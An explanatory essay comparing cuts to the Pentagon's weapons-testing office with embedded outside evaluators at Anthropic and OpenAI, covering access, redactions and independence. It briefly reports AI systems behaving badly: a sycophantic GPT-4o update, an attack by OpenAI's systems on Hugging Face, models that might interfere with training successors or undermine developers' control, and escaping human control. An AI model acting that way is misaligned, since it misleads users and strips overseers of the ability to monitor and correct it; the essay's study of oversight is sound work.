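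The main arguments for closer integration are that it saves time and makes better use of scarce skills. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon require testers to help shape acquisition strategies, test repeatedly as the design develops, and get continuing input from users. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five more. A full merger would go further and let a small programme use one team of AI specialists, one set of equipment and one database for both kinds of testing. It would also avoid duplicate tests.

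The two testing teams can get most of these advantages by planning together and sharing records, without reporting to the same person. Merging them makes more sense for a low-stakes tool whose buyer cannot afford two teams, but someone outside the project should still make the final judgement.

Most AI companies already have something like the merged organisation. Their safety testers and product teams work for the same chief executive, who decides when to release a model. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, no outside office had the job of reporting those doubts.

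### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency", according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

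The size of the cut depends on the starting point. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76%. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* reports a defence official's figure of 82 civilians actually on the staff before the order, which would make the cut 63%. The authorised posts listed by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office had regained 15 authorised posts by January.

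The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but its civilian posts fell by a larger proportion. Based on GAO's breakdown of posts, the office went from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly six in June 2025, then to about four in January 2026 if the list stayed the same length. Staff told GAO they had received more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. The office also lost senior civilians who had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms.

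Fast-track programmes get especially little attention. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route for fielding weapons quickly, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of the office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

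These figures are good evidence that the office can now do less, but they do not show that worse weapons have reached the troops. GAO relied on documents and interviews, and the office's staff had an interest in describing the cuts as harmful. The list also became shorter for several reasons. The armed services still run their own operational tests, so a programme that leaves the list may still be tested.

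But the harm would be hard to detect, because the office's job is to find and report faults that others miss or play down. A fall in reported faults could mean that weapons had improved or that fewer people were looking for faults. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's concern about "undocumented shortfalls".

The law protects the director better than the staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President must choose the director without regard to political affiliation and must give Congress the reasons for removing the director. The Secretary of Defense still removed most of the people who supply the director with evidence. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

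GAO also asked who should hold old test results. The office relies on a data repository managed by a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the department may need its own. The order ended contractor support within seven days. If access to past results depends on a contract, testers could lose the records they need to estimate how much less reliable a typical vehicle becomes in the field.

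### METR at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators of AI models often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the company may already be using the model internally, and the model could interfere with the training of its successor. It adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety research organisation, hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit if this argument was accepted. But weapons programmes have had the same problem with tests that begin after the design is finished.

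In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In October the company began giving such access to a team from METR, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR staff now have space and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

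METR had already begun a detailed assessment in August of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

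*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what this access revealed, which an evaluator with only Anthropic's public report could not have found. In that report, published in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two. In the version METR read, Anthropic was less certain and allowed that it might already have passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

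METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is believable for a report about how to speed up AI research, but a company could also use it to hide something embarrassing. METR was allowed to say when a conclusion depended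 on redacted evidence, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives another reason to share the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict. An accountant's verdict can be useful without the underlying records because accountants broadly agree on how to check a company's books. But researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same data. Other researchers can improve the methods only if they see some of the data.

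METR's closeness to the industry is another concern. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published disagreement is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

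The new terms are still a clear improvement on the earlier agreement under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. The company then signed agreements with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November.

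Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

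The table compares the arrangements with the fullest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic could decline requests | A set of four claims about subversion | An agreed review of alignment tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| What the evaluator sees | Scores of unreleased models, training measurements, staff interviews | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, staff interviews | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |
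| What the company can redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can publish | Its own conclusions, and whether redactions affected them | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilot's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a model may do its most worrying work before release. However, the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report. As with the Pentagon's test director, someone outside the project sees all the evidence even if the public does not.

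The rules on conversations could also hide problems. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI refused and how this limits the conclusions.

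NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. An engineer with a complaint about a manager might reasonably stay silent as a result. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

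Goodfire's work is the least like an independent test. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to developer testing than to outside evaluation. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### The auditors promised to the White House

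Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. According to Anthropic's summary, they pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

A pledge worded that way does not specify who would set an auditor's scope, which data the auditor would see, what the company could redact or who could publish. A company could satisfy it with anything from METR's arrangement at Anthropic to a private report on paperwork. OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, even though the assessments fall short of Altman's earlier promise.

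In June 2026 the EU AI Office was still asking experts how independent outside evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have (*Call for participants*, 2026). Transluce plans to describe the conditions it works under using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators did the same, readers could at least compare those conditions across evaluators.

### Access to real users

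None of these arrangements appears to give evaluators access to customers or a random sample of customers' conversations. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. Transluce's transcripts come from training and evaluation runs, so Transluce may learn whether OpenAI's tests are well designed, but not whether they predict what happens to a person who asks ChatGPT about a headache.

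For some risks, the most relevant real users are the developer's own staff. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the people using it for that work are Anthropic's employees. In informal polls, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models, so this was not an operational test.

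Privacy is a good reason not to let outsiders browse customers' conversations, but it does not rule out all access. An evaluator could write the instructions for an AI grader, have the developer run it on live traffic, and receive only the totals. People could then check a random sample of conversations from customers who had agreed to share them. The evaluator would have to draw the sample, because a developer could hide failures by choosing which conversations to include, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 sessions.

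A customer can also run its own test. A benefits office has the claimants, the clerks and the records of what happened to each claim, so it needs no privileged access to the developer to compare results with and without the chatbot. The office cannot see how the developer trained the model, but it has evidence about what happens to claimants that evaluators such as METR and Apollo lack. Before signing a contract, the office should negotiate the right to publish its results and share them with such evaluators.
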